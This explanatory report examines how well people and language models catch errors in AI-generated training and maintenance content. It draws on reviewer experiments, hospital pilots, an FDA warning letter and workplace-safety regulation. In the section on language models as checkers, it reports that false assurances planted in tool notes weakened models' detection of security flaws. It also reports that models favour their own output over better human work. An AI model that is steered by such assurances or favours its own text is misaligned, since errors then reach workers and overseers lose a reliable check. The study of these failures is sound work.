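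Boredom may play a part, but signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgments, predicts the effect even in a fully alert reviewer. Suppose every item gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion. Correct items average 0 on this scale and faulty items average s, and both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer flags anything above a threshold t. If a share p of the items is faulty, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes overall is

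t = s/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / s

As errors become rarer, p falls and the threshold rises. With s at 2, an illustrative value, the reviewer performs as follows:

| Share of items with an error | Errors missed | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 54% | 2% |
| 2% | 83% | 0.2% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling correct content from errors in all three rows, and only the threshold differs. Raising it is sensible if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. In safety training a miss does far more harm, so the threshold should be much lower.

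In the model, reviewers miss fewer errors when s is larger, that is, when faulty items look more different from correct ones. The value of s is small if a reviewer relies on a feeling that 330 feet seems short, and large if the reviewer has the manual's merging rule open. With s at 5, the reviewer in the last row would miss 4% of the errors instead of 83%. Comparing each claim with the source therefore helps most when errors are rare.

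Epping and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students knew what share of the images was cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells. Taking a majority vote among seven students made the miss rate slightly worse, because voting amplifies the majority's errors and most students were missing these cells. An agency with several reviewers should therefore investigate anything that even one of them flags, rather than let the others overrule it. Reviewers will spend some time on false alarms, but resolving one about a lesson usually takes only another look at the manual.

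Classifying cells at a glance is very different from reading a procedure, and the students had no authoritative source to consult. The direction of the effect probably applies to reviewing procedures better than its size does.

### Remedies tested on people

**Warnings and confidence ratings.** Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who ran the Pakistani trial, later tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half the physicians also saw a notice of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating for each case, shown as a number and a traffic light, which averaged the judgments of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence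 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This trial is the best direct evidence for a remedy, since it was randomized and the graders didn't know who had seen the cues. But the interval is wide, and the true gain could be small. Everyone in the treatment group saw both cues, so we can't tell which one worked. The rating for each case seems more likely to have helped, because physicians can use it to decide where to look, while an average accuracy figure applies equally to right and wrong answers. In maintenance training, however, if all three models share a gap, the rating will show a green light for the very error that needs attention. An agency that copies the idea should first try it on known errors and record how often the light is green when it should be red.

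**Deciding before seeing the output.** People who see the AI's answer first tend to base their own judgment on it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before making up their own minds. The effect in physicians was particularly strong when the AI's explanation came first. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, cite earlier work in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance.

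Reviewers of training content can work out the parts that matter before reading the draft, though they can't do this for every lesson in full. For the lane-closure lesson, the reviewer would open the manual, calculate the taper for a 12-foot lane at 55 mph, write down 660 feet, and then read the draft. The same method might help reviewers catch omissions if they first list the required steps and warnings from the source. The experiments tested medical judgments, so applying the method to training content is an extrapolation. The method resembles the independent double-check that nurses in the children's hospital almost never carried out, which is a reason to expect that busy reviewers will skip it unless they have to enter their figure in the form before it displays the draft.

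**Planted errors.** Mixing known errors into the work can keep reviewers alert and show how many they catch. Epping and colleagues tested a version of this on 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and users received feedback on those. Of the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the known-answer images were also cancerous, users missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. When half of the known-answer images were cancerous, misses fell and false alarms rose, making the two much more balanced.

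Imitating this in a training department would take many planted errors. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, raising the share of faulty answers to 20% means adding 225 more, and somebody has to write, track and remove each one before release. Planting only a few errors may not make reviewers much more alert. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small and come from a few participants, and over the whole experiment, people who had already seen a visible failure did no better than those who hadn't. Still, the results suggest that any increase in alertness after catching one error can fade within minutes.

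The effect of feedback on missed errors may last longer. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Everyone received the results, so practice could account for some or all of the increase.

Planted errors are the only practical way for an agency to measure its own detection rate, even if they don't improve anyone's vigilance. The estimate will be rough. A reviewer who finds 12 of 25 planted errors has a measured rate of 48%, but the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 67%. The planted errors should resemble real ones and include missing steps as well as wrong digits, which are easy to invent but may be easier to find than omissions.

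**Asking for a probability.** Some DiagnosUs users gave the likelihood that a cell was cancerous instead of answering yes or no. This preserves doubts that a yes-or-no answer throws away. Epping and colleagues also corrected the likelihoods with a formula fitted to the known-answer images:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(q / (1 − q)) + β

Here q is the stated likelihood, f is the corrected one, and α and β are constants that describe how people's estimates go wrong. If α is 1 and β is 1.4, a stated 30% becomes about 63%. When cancerous cells made up their natural 20% share of the feedback images, a majority vote of nine people's yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. With averaged and corrected likelihoods, the group missed about 9% and raised false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells. Correcting each person's answers without also correcting the group's average made misses more common.

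No maintenance agency has nine instructors to spare for each lesson, or enough past errors to fit the formula reliably. But an agency could still replace the approval box with a question about how likely the page is to contain an error. A reviewer who puts the chance at 30% would approve the page if the only options were to approve or reject it, but a 30% chance of a wrong isolation step is reason enough to check the manual.

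**Showing the reasoning or the source.** In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of presenting GPT-4's advice in an experiment with 101 US radiologists. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

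Their own figures support this only weakly. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the basic output. With a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they followed the wrong first choice 80% of the time. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%), so some of the gain came from better advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for this, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Clear explanations may therefore improve a training lesson without making it easier to review.

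Unlike an explanation, a link to the source lets the reviewer check the claim against something the model didn't write. Liu and Gao cite research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a finding that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. Both findings support opening the exact page of the manual beside the draft. However, none of these experiments compared reviewers with and without such a link. The aircraft assistant that retrieved the wrong page also shows that a link can mislead.

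### Language models as checkers

A language model might catch some of the errors people miss if it checks the draft first, but the results depend heavily on the model and on what it has to find. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine learning papers. Every error contradicted something else in the same paper, so a careful reader could find it without outside knowledge. Two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when Alharbi simply asked for a review, and 22.2% when he added an instruction to cross-check numbers, figures and references.

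Detection varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of error. With the ordinary instructions, Pixtral-Large found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims and between 20% and 36% of the altered numbers. Qwen found almost none of the altered numbers. Neither model detected reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy fell where the tables showed it rising. In a training lesson, the same mistake might be an instruction to shorten a taper as traffic gets faster. Supplying the papers' figures made detection worse, and half of the reviews written without figures described figures the model had never received. A person should therefore check any drawing or diagram.

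Both models are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-5.5 found 71 of Litvak's 100 planted errors. The papers and errors were different, so the gap between 22 and 71 isn't a clean measure of progress, but current models are clearly much better checkers than Alharbi's two. That 71% is also higher than the rates for physicians and programmers in the experiments above, though the task was different. The omissions that every system missed in Litvak's test remain the main reason not to rely on a model alone.

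The notes given to an AI reviewer can also affect whether it catches errors. Liu and Gao had language models look for security flaws in program code, with notes from an analysis tool. Notes that falsely stated a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes that falsely stated a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. The pattern held on average across eleven configurations from four vendors. If an AI reviewer of a maintenance lesson behaves similarly, a sentence such as "this procedure includes all required isolation steps" could make it less likely to look for a missing step.

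Telling the models to treat assurances with suspicion worked in one set of tests and failed in the next. A better approach had the model check each note against the code in a separate request, and the final review then showed which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, without lowering it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. The method can't find a missing step that no note mentions.

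AI reviewers can also reject correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports 4,551 judgments by language models on compliance tasks and finds that elaborate records of how the work was done led some models to make this mistake confidently. An agency should therefore test an AI checker on correct lessons as well as faulty ones, since instructors who keep checking false alarms may stop reading the flags.

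The checker should preferably not be the model that wrote the draft. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that recent models preferred their own output to better human work in research tasks. An AI reviewer with that preference could also change an instructor's accurate sentence back into the model's own wording.

Combining a machine's flags with a person's reading can work very well. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised the number of cancers found in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. The cancers were rarer than errors are in most training material, so review can work even when the targets are rare. But the system read mammograms, and the radiologist could check a flag quickly by looking at the marked spot.

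Reviewers who see an AI's prompts can become more likely to miss errors that the AI did not flag. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% with the AI's prompts. The study was small and used a set of cases with unusually many errors, but it still gives an agency good reason to have instructors read a lesson before they see an AI checker's marks, because an unmarked page can look as if someone has already approved it.

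### Instructors with the manual open and no patient waiting

Nobody has yet run these experiments on instructors who review maintenance lessons. Unlike most of the physicians, these instructors can stop when they are tired, ask a colleague, or hold a lesson back for a week. Many of their questions also have one right answer on a known page, which is rarely true of a diagnosis. For a figure such as the 660-foot taper, an instructor who looks up every number should do much better than one third.

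A manual helps only if the instructor consults it. The physicians in Qazi's study had reference works and an average of 12 and a half minutes per case, and the programmers could open the requirements with one click. Many in both groups still accepted wrong material, so providing the manual is unlikely to be enough. Requiring the instructor to record the page and the figure found there would be safer, since that is hard to do without opening the manual. This would help less with omissions, because the draft contains no figure to look up.

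The rarity of real errors has the opposite effect, since an instructor who has approved 200 good answers this month may be less watchful than a physician who met four bad drafts in 18. Whether the open manual outweighs this will depend on the instructor, the subject and how strictly the agency enforces the lookup, so a rate borrowed from medicine could be too high or too low. One third is a reasonable planning figure for ordinary reading until an agency has planted errors in its own lessons and counted how many its reviewers correct.

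## Review in everyday use: field studies and a case of no review

A reviewer who finds one third of the errors is better than no reviewer, but an organization short of expertise may not use one. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, used AI to write the documents that governed its production and did not check them properly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the plant in October 2025 and sent its owner a warning letter on April 2, 2026.

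### What happened at Purolea

According to FDA's letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm's owner told investigators that she had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents wrote product specifications, procedures and master production records (the templates workers follow for each batch). FDA found that the firm had failed to review these documents for accuracy and compliance.

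The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. When they told the firm that the law requires this, it replied that it hadn't known because its AI agent had never mentioned the requirement.

FDA could object without a rule about AI because the regulation, available on eCFR, requires a drug maker's quality control unit to approve or reject every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity, regardless of who or what wrote it. This was FDA's fourth warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). The article cites the consultant Asa Waldstein, who considers it the first to discuss AI in quality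 systems in detail.

The letter establishes that the firm used generated documents without adequate review and missed a legal duty. FDA reports no injury and doesn't identify a wrong statement in any of the documents. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), described the unreviewed material as "completely inaccurate", a stronger claim than FDA made. The only account of what the agent left out comes from the firm, which had a reason to blame the agent, and the letter doesn't include the questions the firm asked.

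The plant also had problems besides its use of AI. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the building, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. A company run this way might have skipped process validation even if it hadn't used AI.

Whether review would have caught the missing requirement depends on who reviewed the procedures. Richardson said that "no one knows enough to know what AI is telling you is wrong". An employee who had never heard of process validation could have approved every generated procedure. To find the gap, a reviewer would have had to start from the regulation, just as a reviewer of the antenna instructions would have had to start from the source to find the missing master switch.

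If Purolea resumes production, FDA requires an authorized member of its quality unit to review and clear any AI output. This would help only if the reviewer knows the rules. The documents were working procedures in a drug plant rather than training material. But a maintenance department whose last specialist has retired could easily end up in the same position, with the strongest reason to use the tool and nobody who can check the result.

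### Drafted messages in hospitals

Hospitals have studied what happens when professionals review generated text in their daily work. In April 2023, the records company Epic announced a pilot in which a language model drafts replies to patients' messages. Many US health systems have since introduced such tools widely, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care* (2025), a statement from the American Society of Nephrology. Biro and colleagues could measure how many errors physicians missed because they had planted the errors themselves. Live pilots can't easily do this, because nobody knows how many errors the real drafts contain. They mostly measure how often clinicians use the drafts, how much they edit them, and how long it takes.

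*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes 23 studies. Seven took place in live record systems, all using GPT-4. In the pilots that measured use, clinicians started from the draft no more than 20% of the time on average. In one pilot, use rose to 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses, but clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

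Reply time did not change significantly in the pilots, and in one of them clinicians spent longer reading. Many clinicians still believed the drafts made them more efficient, and in one pilot their scores for task load and work exhaustion were lower. That relief is worth having, but a training department that wants to know whether generated lessons save its instructors time should record the hours, because the instructors' impressions may be wrong.

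A later review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), also reports low use and a near-universal need for editing before sending. It adds little independent confirmation because the two reviews share several authors and cover many of the same pilots.

Physicians at a Dutch hospital used AI drafts more often. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 physicians who sent 919 replies over 16 weeks in 2024. The physicians started from the GPT-4 draft in 58% of cases, but only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, kept more than a tenth of the draft's wording.

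| How the physician replied | Median time before starting to write | Median writing time | Median total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| From the draft, keeping more than a tenth | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
| From the draft, keeping less than a tenth | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

Physicians who kept much of the draft wrote faster but spent longer before they began, so their total time barely changed. They spent an extra 19 seconds before writing, and the typical draft they worked from had 53 words. Someone reading 240 words a minute needs about 13 seconds to read that draft, which leaves six seconds for checking. This comparison is rough, because the messages differed and physicians could also check facts while editing, but it suggests that most of the extra time went into reading the draft and little into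 comparing it with the patient's record.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of safe use, but they did not count errors in the drafts or the replies. The hospital did build in one sensible protection by using software with no button for sending a draft straight to the patient, so a physician always had to open it first.

### What editing does and does not measure

Frequent editing could mean that reviewers are catching errors, or only that they prefer their own wording. A Dartmouth project helps to separate the two. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. They used nearly all of them to train models and built test sets of 100 to 300 messages from the rest. A language model then compared each AI draft with a clinician's own reply, sentence by sentence.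 Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. The researchers combined the two for each message:

edit score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best commercial model in the test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, averaged 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. When they used one clinician's reply as the "draft" for another, the score was 0.24. A colleague's answer would therefore need about as much rewriting as the AI's. Most of that rewriting can't be error correction, unless clinicians are usually wrong. An agency that counts its instructors' edits to generated lessons will learn how much the instructors changed, but not how many errors they found.

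Some of the differences did matter. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%, compared with 2% and 5% for three small models without special instructions. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to change her diet because of the drug, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A chatbot would make the same kind of mistake if it answered a trainee's question about taper length without asking how fast the traffic moves.

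Dartmouth also warns that physicians may spend more time correcting a draft than they would have spent writing the reply. This is plausible, but the project timed no one, and its models never drafted live messages. Tim Burdick, a family physician who worked on it, says colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on short messages. He guesses that the benefit becomes substantial only when a physician has to change less than 30% of a draft. The Dutch timings give the warning some support. Physicians who discarded almost the whole draft had the longest median total time, 14 seconds more than those who started from a blank page. But the Dutch researchers describe the total times as similar across the groups.

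The edit score also counts every change as the same amount of work. But adding a missing question takes longer than deleting an unnecessary sentence, and the physician first has to notice that the question is missing.

Hospitals also use AI to write up visits, and their physicians correct details that could harm a patient if wrong. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) lists names, doses and test details among the common edits. It is harder to find out how much physicians miss. In a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used AI for 7,545 notes and formally evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%, for errors.

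The most encouraging figure for everyday review comes from speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record* (2026) reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced this way from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer can compare such notes with a recording or with memory of what was said, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, whereas a language model's errors usually do. An instructor with the manual open can make a similar comparison, but only for the parts of a lesson that the manual covers.

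### Invented references that passed review

Scientific papers allow a much larger test of everyday review because it is possible to check whether the works they cite exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against scholarly databases. A small share of references has always failed to match, often because the title is garbled or the work is obscure, but that share stayed roughly level until late 2022 and then rose. The researchers counted only the rise above the earlier level as invented references, and estimated that four large collections would gain 146,932 of them in 2025. Their data ended in August, so the total assumes that the trend continued to December.

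Many of these references appeared in papers that had not been peer reviewed, because three of the four collections hold preprints, which researchers post before a journal has accepted them. But the fourth, PubMed Central, consists of peer-reviewed articles, and it accounted for 8,140 of the roughly 12,700 invented references in August 2025. Authors, reviewers and editors had missed these, though they made up only 0.27% of the collection's references.

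Zhao and colleagues also traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Everyone involved between preprint and publication had together removed about 15%, less than half of the one third used as a planning figure for ordinary reading. The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers, since journals rarely ask them to look up every reference. The result shows what happens to errors when nobody is specifically assigned to catch them, even though each takes only a minute to check.

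The invented references mostly appeared in small numbers among many real ones. If one of a paper's 50 references is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 10% chance of finding it. An instructor who looks up a few figures in a long lesson is similarly unlikely to find a single wrong one.

Inexperience seemed to matter too. Preprints with invented references had senior authors who had published far less than those on comparable papers. Invented references were also less common in preprints with more co-authors. Larger teams may check references more, though they may instead rely less on AI to find them.

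According to the researchers, science is probably the best case because it has indexes of nearly everything published. They expect more errors to survive in places such as company knowledge bases. But an agency can order someone to look up every figure in its manual, an advantage the researchers don't consider. Their argument is stronger for claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. They believe this problem is more common than invented references and much harder to detect. The assistants that offered operators a real but irrelevant flowchart step made a similar mistake.

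Errors that pass review can also get into the sources people later use to check facts. Some invented works now have entries in Google Scholar because published papers cite them. Similarly, if an agency adds AI-generated lessons to the documents its chatbot draws on, the chatbot's answers could cite lessons that contain errors.

### When the checking tool is wrong

Checking references by computer has its own risks. In January 2026, the first version of a paper by H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent surveys of language-model research led to no identifiable work. A reader asked how the figure fitted the paper's own breakdown of the failures, which prompted a re-examination. İlter withdrew the figure in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026).

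The original software extracted citations from PF files, which often loses the spaces between words. As a result, it joined valid identifiers to the text that followed them, failed to find them online and reported the citations as invented. It also counted fragments of tables, and it extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

For the new audit, İlter read the reference lists from the authors' source files and examined doubtful entries by hand. Of 9,012 references that could be checked, 13 (0.14%) were fabricated. The old software had flagged 939 citations but none of these 13, nine of which were in papers it had failed to read.

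Most of the 13 citations combined real elements. Nine paired a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two of those nine also had the real work's correct identifier, so looking it up would have seemed to confirm them. The 330-foot merging taper is deceptive for the same reason.

An AI assistant helped prepare the verdicts behind the new count, and no second person checked them independently. But even if all four references that İlter could not settle were fabricated, the rate would rise only to 0.19%.

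This correction doesn't overturn the larger estimate. Zhao and colleagues also extracted some references from PDFs, but they subtract a pre-2022 baseline, which removes any fault that was equally common before then. Their rate for arXiv, the preprint server that hosts the 50 surveys, was 0.39% in August 2025, which is much closer to 0.14% than to 17%. The two studies differ in how the errors are spread, since 11 of İlter's 13 were in just two papers, but with so few cases that could be chance.

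An agency that uses software to check lessons against its manuals, or to estimate its chatbot's error rate, could likewise count correct items as errors or miss real ones. It should have someone examine samples of both the flagged items and those that passed. The software should also report a failed lookup as "not checked" instead of counting it as an error.

### Looking for injuries

Two general web searches for an injury traced to AI-written training or maintenance instructions found no real case. They did not cover incident databases or accident investigators' reports, where such a case would be more likely to appear.

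*When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?*, an article in EHS Today, describes an invented case of AI-generated training used without review. A safety manager asks AI for a procedure to lock out industrial machinery (cut its power and secure it before anyone reaches in) without saying which machine. The result looks complete and includes a quiz, so the manager adds the company logo and assigns it to the workers. Two months later, one of them is seriously injured. The story is believable, but it isn't evidence that this has happened.

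The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that nobody has been hurt. Suppose drivers crash into a work zone with a 330-foot taper. An investigator can measure the taper, compare it with the plan and conclude that the crew set it too short. To trace that mistake to AI-generated training, the investigator also has to ask what the crew learned, obtain the module, compare it with the manual and find out that a language model wrote it. The investigator may well stop at "inadequate training" and recommend a refresher course, which might use the same module.

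An injury is unlikely to be traced to its source even if each step is fairly likely. If investigators asked exactly what the worker was taught in one case in four, checked the lesson against the manual in one in five of those, and recorded that AI wrote it in one in five of those, they would trace one such injury in 100. If 20 had occurred, the chance that none was traced would be 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The fractions are invented, but they show how 20 injuries could easily occur without any being publicly traced.

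Live answers are harder still to trace because the text may no longer exist. Even at Purolea, where the documents were available, AI's role is on record because the owner told inspectors about it.

The lack of reported cases is some evidence that generated lessons are not injuring workers often. If they were, some of the workers' lawyers would probably have found out, since they have good reason to ask who wrote the instructions. But few maintenance agencies have used these tools for long, so there has been little time for such injuries to occur. An agency can make its own cases traceable by keeping its chatbot's answers, marking which lessons a model drafted, and asking in every accident investigation what the worker had learned and from what text.

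## What laws and standards require of those who approve training content

In the US, the employer usually has the legal duty to check training content, and often nobody outside the company has to review it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the main US regulator of workplace safety, requires training under many of its standards but doesn't approve or endorse particular programs, according to the trade magazine ISHN. An employer has the same duty to train its workers whether it buys a course, writes one, or has a language model write it.

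### A trainer to ask, and practice with real equipment

OSHA explains its standards in letters answering written questions. The letters can't create new obligations, but they show how the agency interprets existing ones. OSHA (2019) states in one letter that online training is insufficient unless it includes hands-on practice and lets trainees ask a qualified trainer questions and get timely answers. A telephone hotline is enough for the questions, though OSHA (1999) specifies in an earlier letter that the trainer must be available during the training.

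The letters predate ChatGPT, so they don't settle whether a chatbot could replace the trainer. "Qualified trainer" most naturally means a person, even though a chatbot answers faster than any hotline. Under the 2019 letter, a trainer should also watch trainees handle the equipment and judge whether they have mastered it. An employer whose trainees can only ask a chatbot therefore takes a legal risk. A trainer on call can also check the chatbot's live answers, but only trainees who doubt an answer will call.

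OSHA (1994) urged employers to be wary of relying solely on generic packaged courses, and OSHA (2020) points out that electric power work needs training specific to the site or job, which an online course may not provide. Generated courses can lack this content, and Tobin warns that they can also miss the legal requirements of the place where the trainee works. In a power company, either omission could be a legal violation as well as poor teaching.

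The power standard (29 CFR 1910.269) also requires workers to demonstrate proficiency before their training counts as complete. It suggests keeping training records but doesn't require them, and according to the 2019 letter, OSHA's standards generally don't require a trainee's signature. An employer could therefore comply and still be unable to show what a lesson contained on the day a worker took it.

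Highway crews employed by state and local governments may have less protection, because federal OSHA has no authority over them. They depend on their state running its own OSHA-approved program. Federal highway rules (23 CFR part 630) require states to ensure that people who design, set up or inspect work zones are trained for the decisions they make, with periodic updates. The states choose the content, so FHWA would have no occasion to see the 330-foot taper lesson before it was taught.

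### What a regulator's approval covers

Rules for railways, aircraft maintenance and nuclear plants are more detailed, but they too leave individual lessons largely to the employer or school:

| Work | Who approves the content | Records | Practical proof of competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US railways | The regulator approves the program, the employer handles the lessons | Courses, qualifications, and the instructor who judged the trainee | Yes, where the program must include on-the-job training |
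| US aircraft maintenance schools | The school, in line with federal certification standards | Student records, kept under an accreditation or quality system | Oral and practical tests for the mechanic's certificate |
| US nuclear plants | The plant operator, using a prescribed design method | Enough for federal inspectors to verify the program | Evaluation during training and on the job |
| British railways, safety-critical work | The employer | Written record of each worker's competence | Assessment by a competent assessor |

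The nuclear row describes the long-standing version of 10 CFR 50.120. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to finish a wholesale revision of its rules by November 2026, so plants should check the current text. EU law has a general duty similar to OSHA's. A 1989 directive on safety at work requires employers to train workers for their specific jobs, and to repeat the training when new equipment or technology is introduced.

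Under the newest of these rules, a training program can be approved without the regulator seeing its individual lessons. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Training, Qualification, and Oversight for Safety-Related Railroad Employees* (2026) took effect on July 14. Railroads and their contractors must submit their training programs to the agency, but a program counts as approved on submission and the employer can start using it immediately. The agency reviews it afterwards, and even parts it finds deficient can stay in use during revision unless it objects. Employers don't have to submit lesson plans, guides or tests unless the agency asks for them.

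An approved program may therefore include lessons that nobody at the agency has read. Others may still rely on the approval. A contractor that trains its own workers can give the railroad a document stating that the agency approved its program, and the railroad must keep it on file. Employers can also adopt a model program that another organization wrote. The developer must announce any revisions, but a notice on its website is enough if the program is freely available there. An employer that doesn't check the site could keep teaching the old version.

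The rule is stricter about practice. If a task takes physical coordination to learn, trainees must normally practice it on the job and satisfy a designated instructor that they can do it. The employer has to record who that instructor was, but not who checked the lesson.

### Duties to review and duties to show results

A duty to review, such as the federal rule that the FDA applied to Purolea, requires somebody to look at the content. Errors can still remain, because a reviewer can formally comply by signing after a quick read.

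Other rules address whether training works. Rail employers must periodically test or inspect their workers and use the findings to decide whether to change the training. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Training Standards Rule* also requires employers with at least 400,000 work hours a year, or roughly 200 full-time workers, to write an annual review of how effective their training is. The nuclear rule requires operators to revise training based on how people perform on the job. US aircraft maintenance schools must keep at least a 70% pass rate on the federal mechanic tests among graduates who take them soon after finishing.

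An advantage of the aviation requirement is that the school doesn't write the test, so a wrong answer key in the school's own quiz won't affect the result. But a school could teach every student one wrong torque value and still far exceed the required 70%.

Field tests have similar limits. Trade groups for smaller railroads and contractors proposed using existing field tests to decide which workers needed refresher training. About 2% of workers on short line and regional railroads fail these tests. The Federal Railroad Administration refused, partly because the tests may not cover all of a worker's critical duties. It does allow workers one attempt to test out of refresher training, on an exam that meets the standard of the original training. A highway agency that cited a low failure rate as proof that its lessons work would have the same problem if its inspectors never measured a taper.

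Results of this kind also come only after people have learned from the lesson, and they measure the trainees rather than the reviewers. None of these rules requires an employer to find out what share of errors its reviewers catch, though the experiments with physicians and programmers suggest employers should worry about that figure.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. "High-risk" is a legal category that carries extra duties. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the output. Under Article 26, organizations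 that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Awareness is a modest goal, and in the Pakistani trial wrong advice lowered scores even among physicians trained in AI. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the act goes further and generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no equivalent rule for education or infrastructure.

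These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now take effect on December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as education and employment, and on August 2, 2028 for those covered by product-safety law. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. A road authority that buys an automatic exam grader in early 2027 may therefore have more than three years before these duties apply to it.

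### Whether a training assistant counts as high-risk

An assistant that answers questions and drafts lessons for maintenance staff probably isn't high-risk. The act's high-risk list covers AI in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of electricity, gas and water, only when the AI is used as a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limits safety components to systems that directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm. It excludes systems that are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented", a description that fits a study aid well.

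The definition adopted in July, two months after the draft guidelines, also covers components whose failure endangers people, and a wrong isolation step could do that. But the component must be part of a product or of another AI system, and a stand-alone chatbot for trainees is hardly part of the grid. The argument for covering an assistant would be stronger if it were built into the software that operators use to switch lines on and off.

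A training tool is more likely to count as high-risk under the act's education and employment categories. The education category covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes in educational and vocational training institutions, so a tool that grades apprentices' exams at a technical college would qualify. It is less clear whether an employer's own training department is such an institution. The employment category covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, or that inform decisions about promotion. A chatbot that was not high-risk could therefore become so if an employer used its logs to score technicians.

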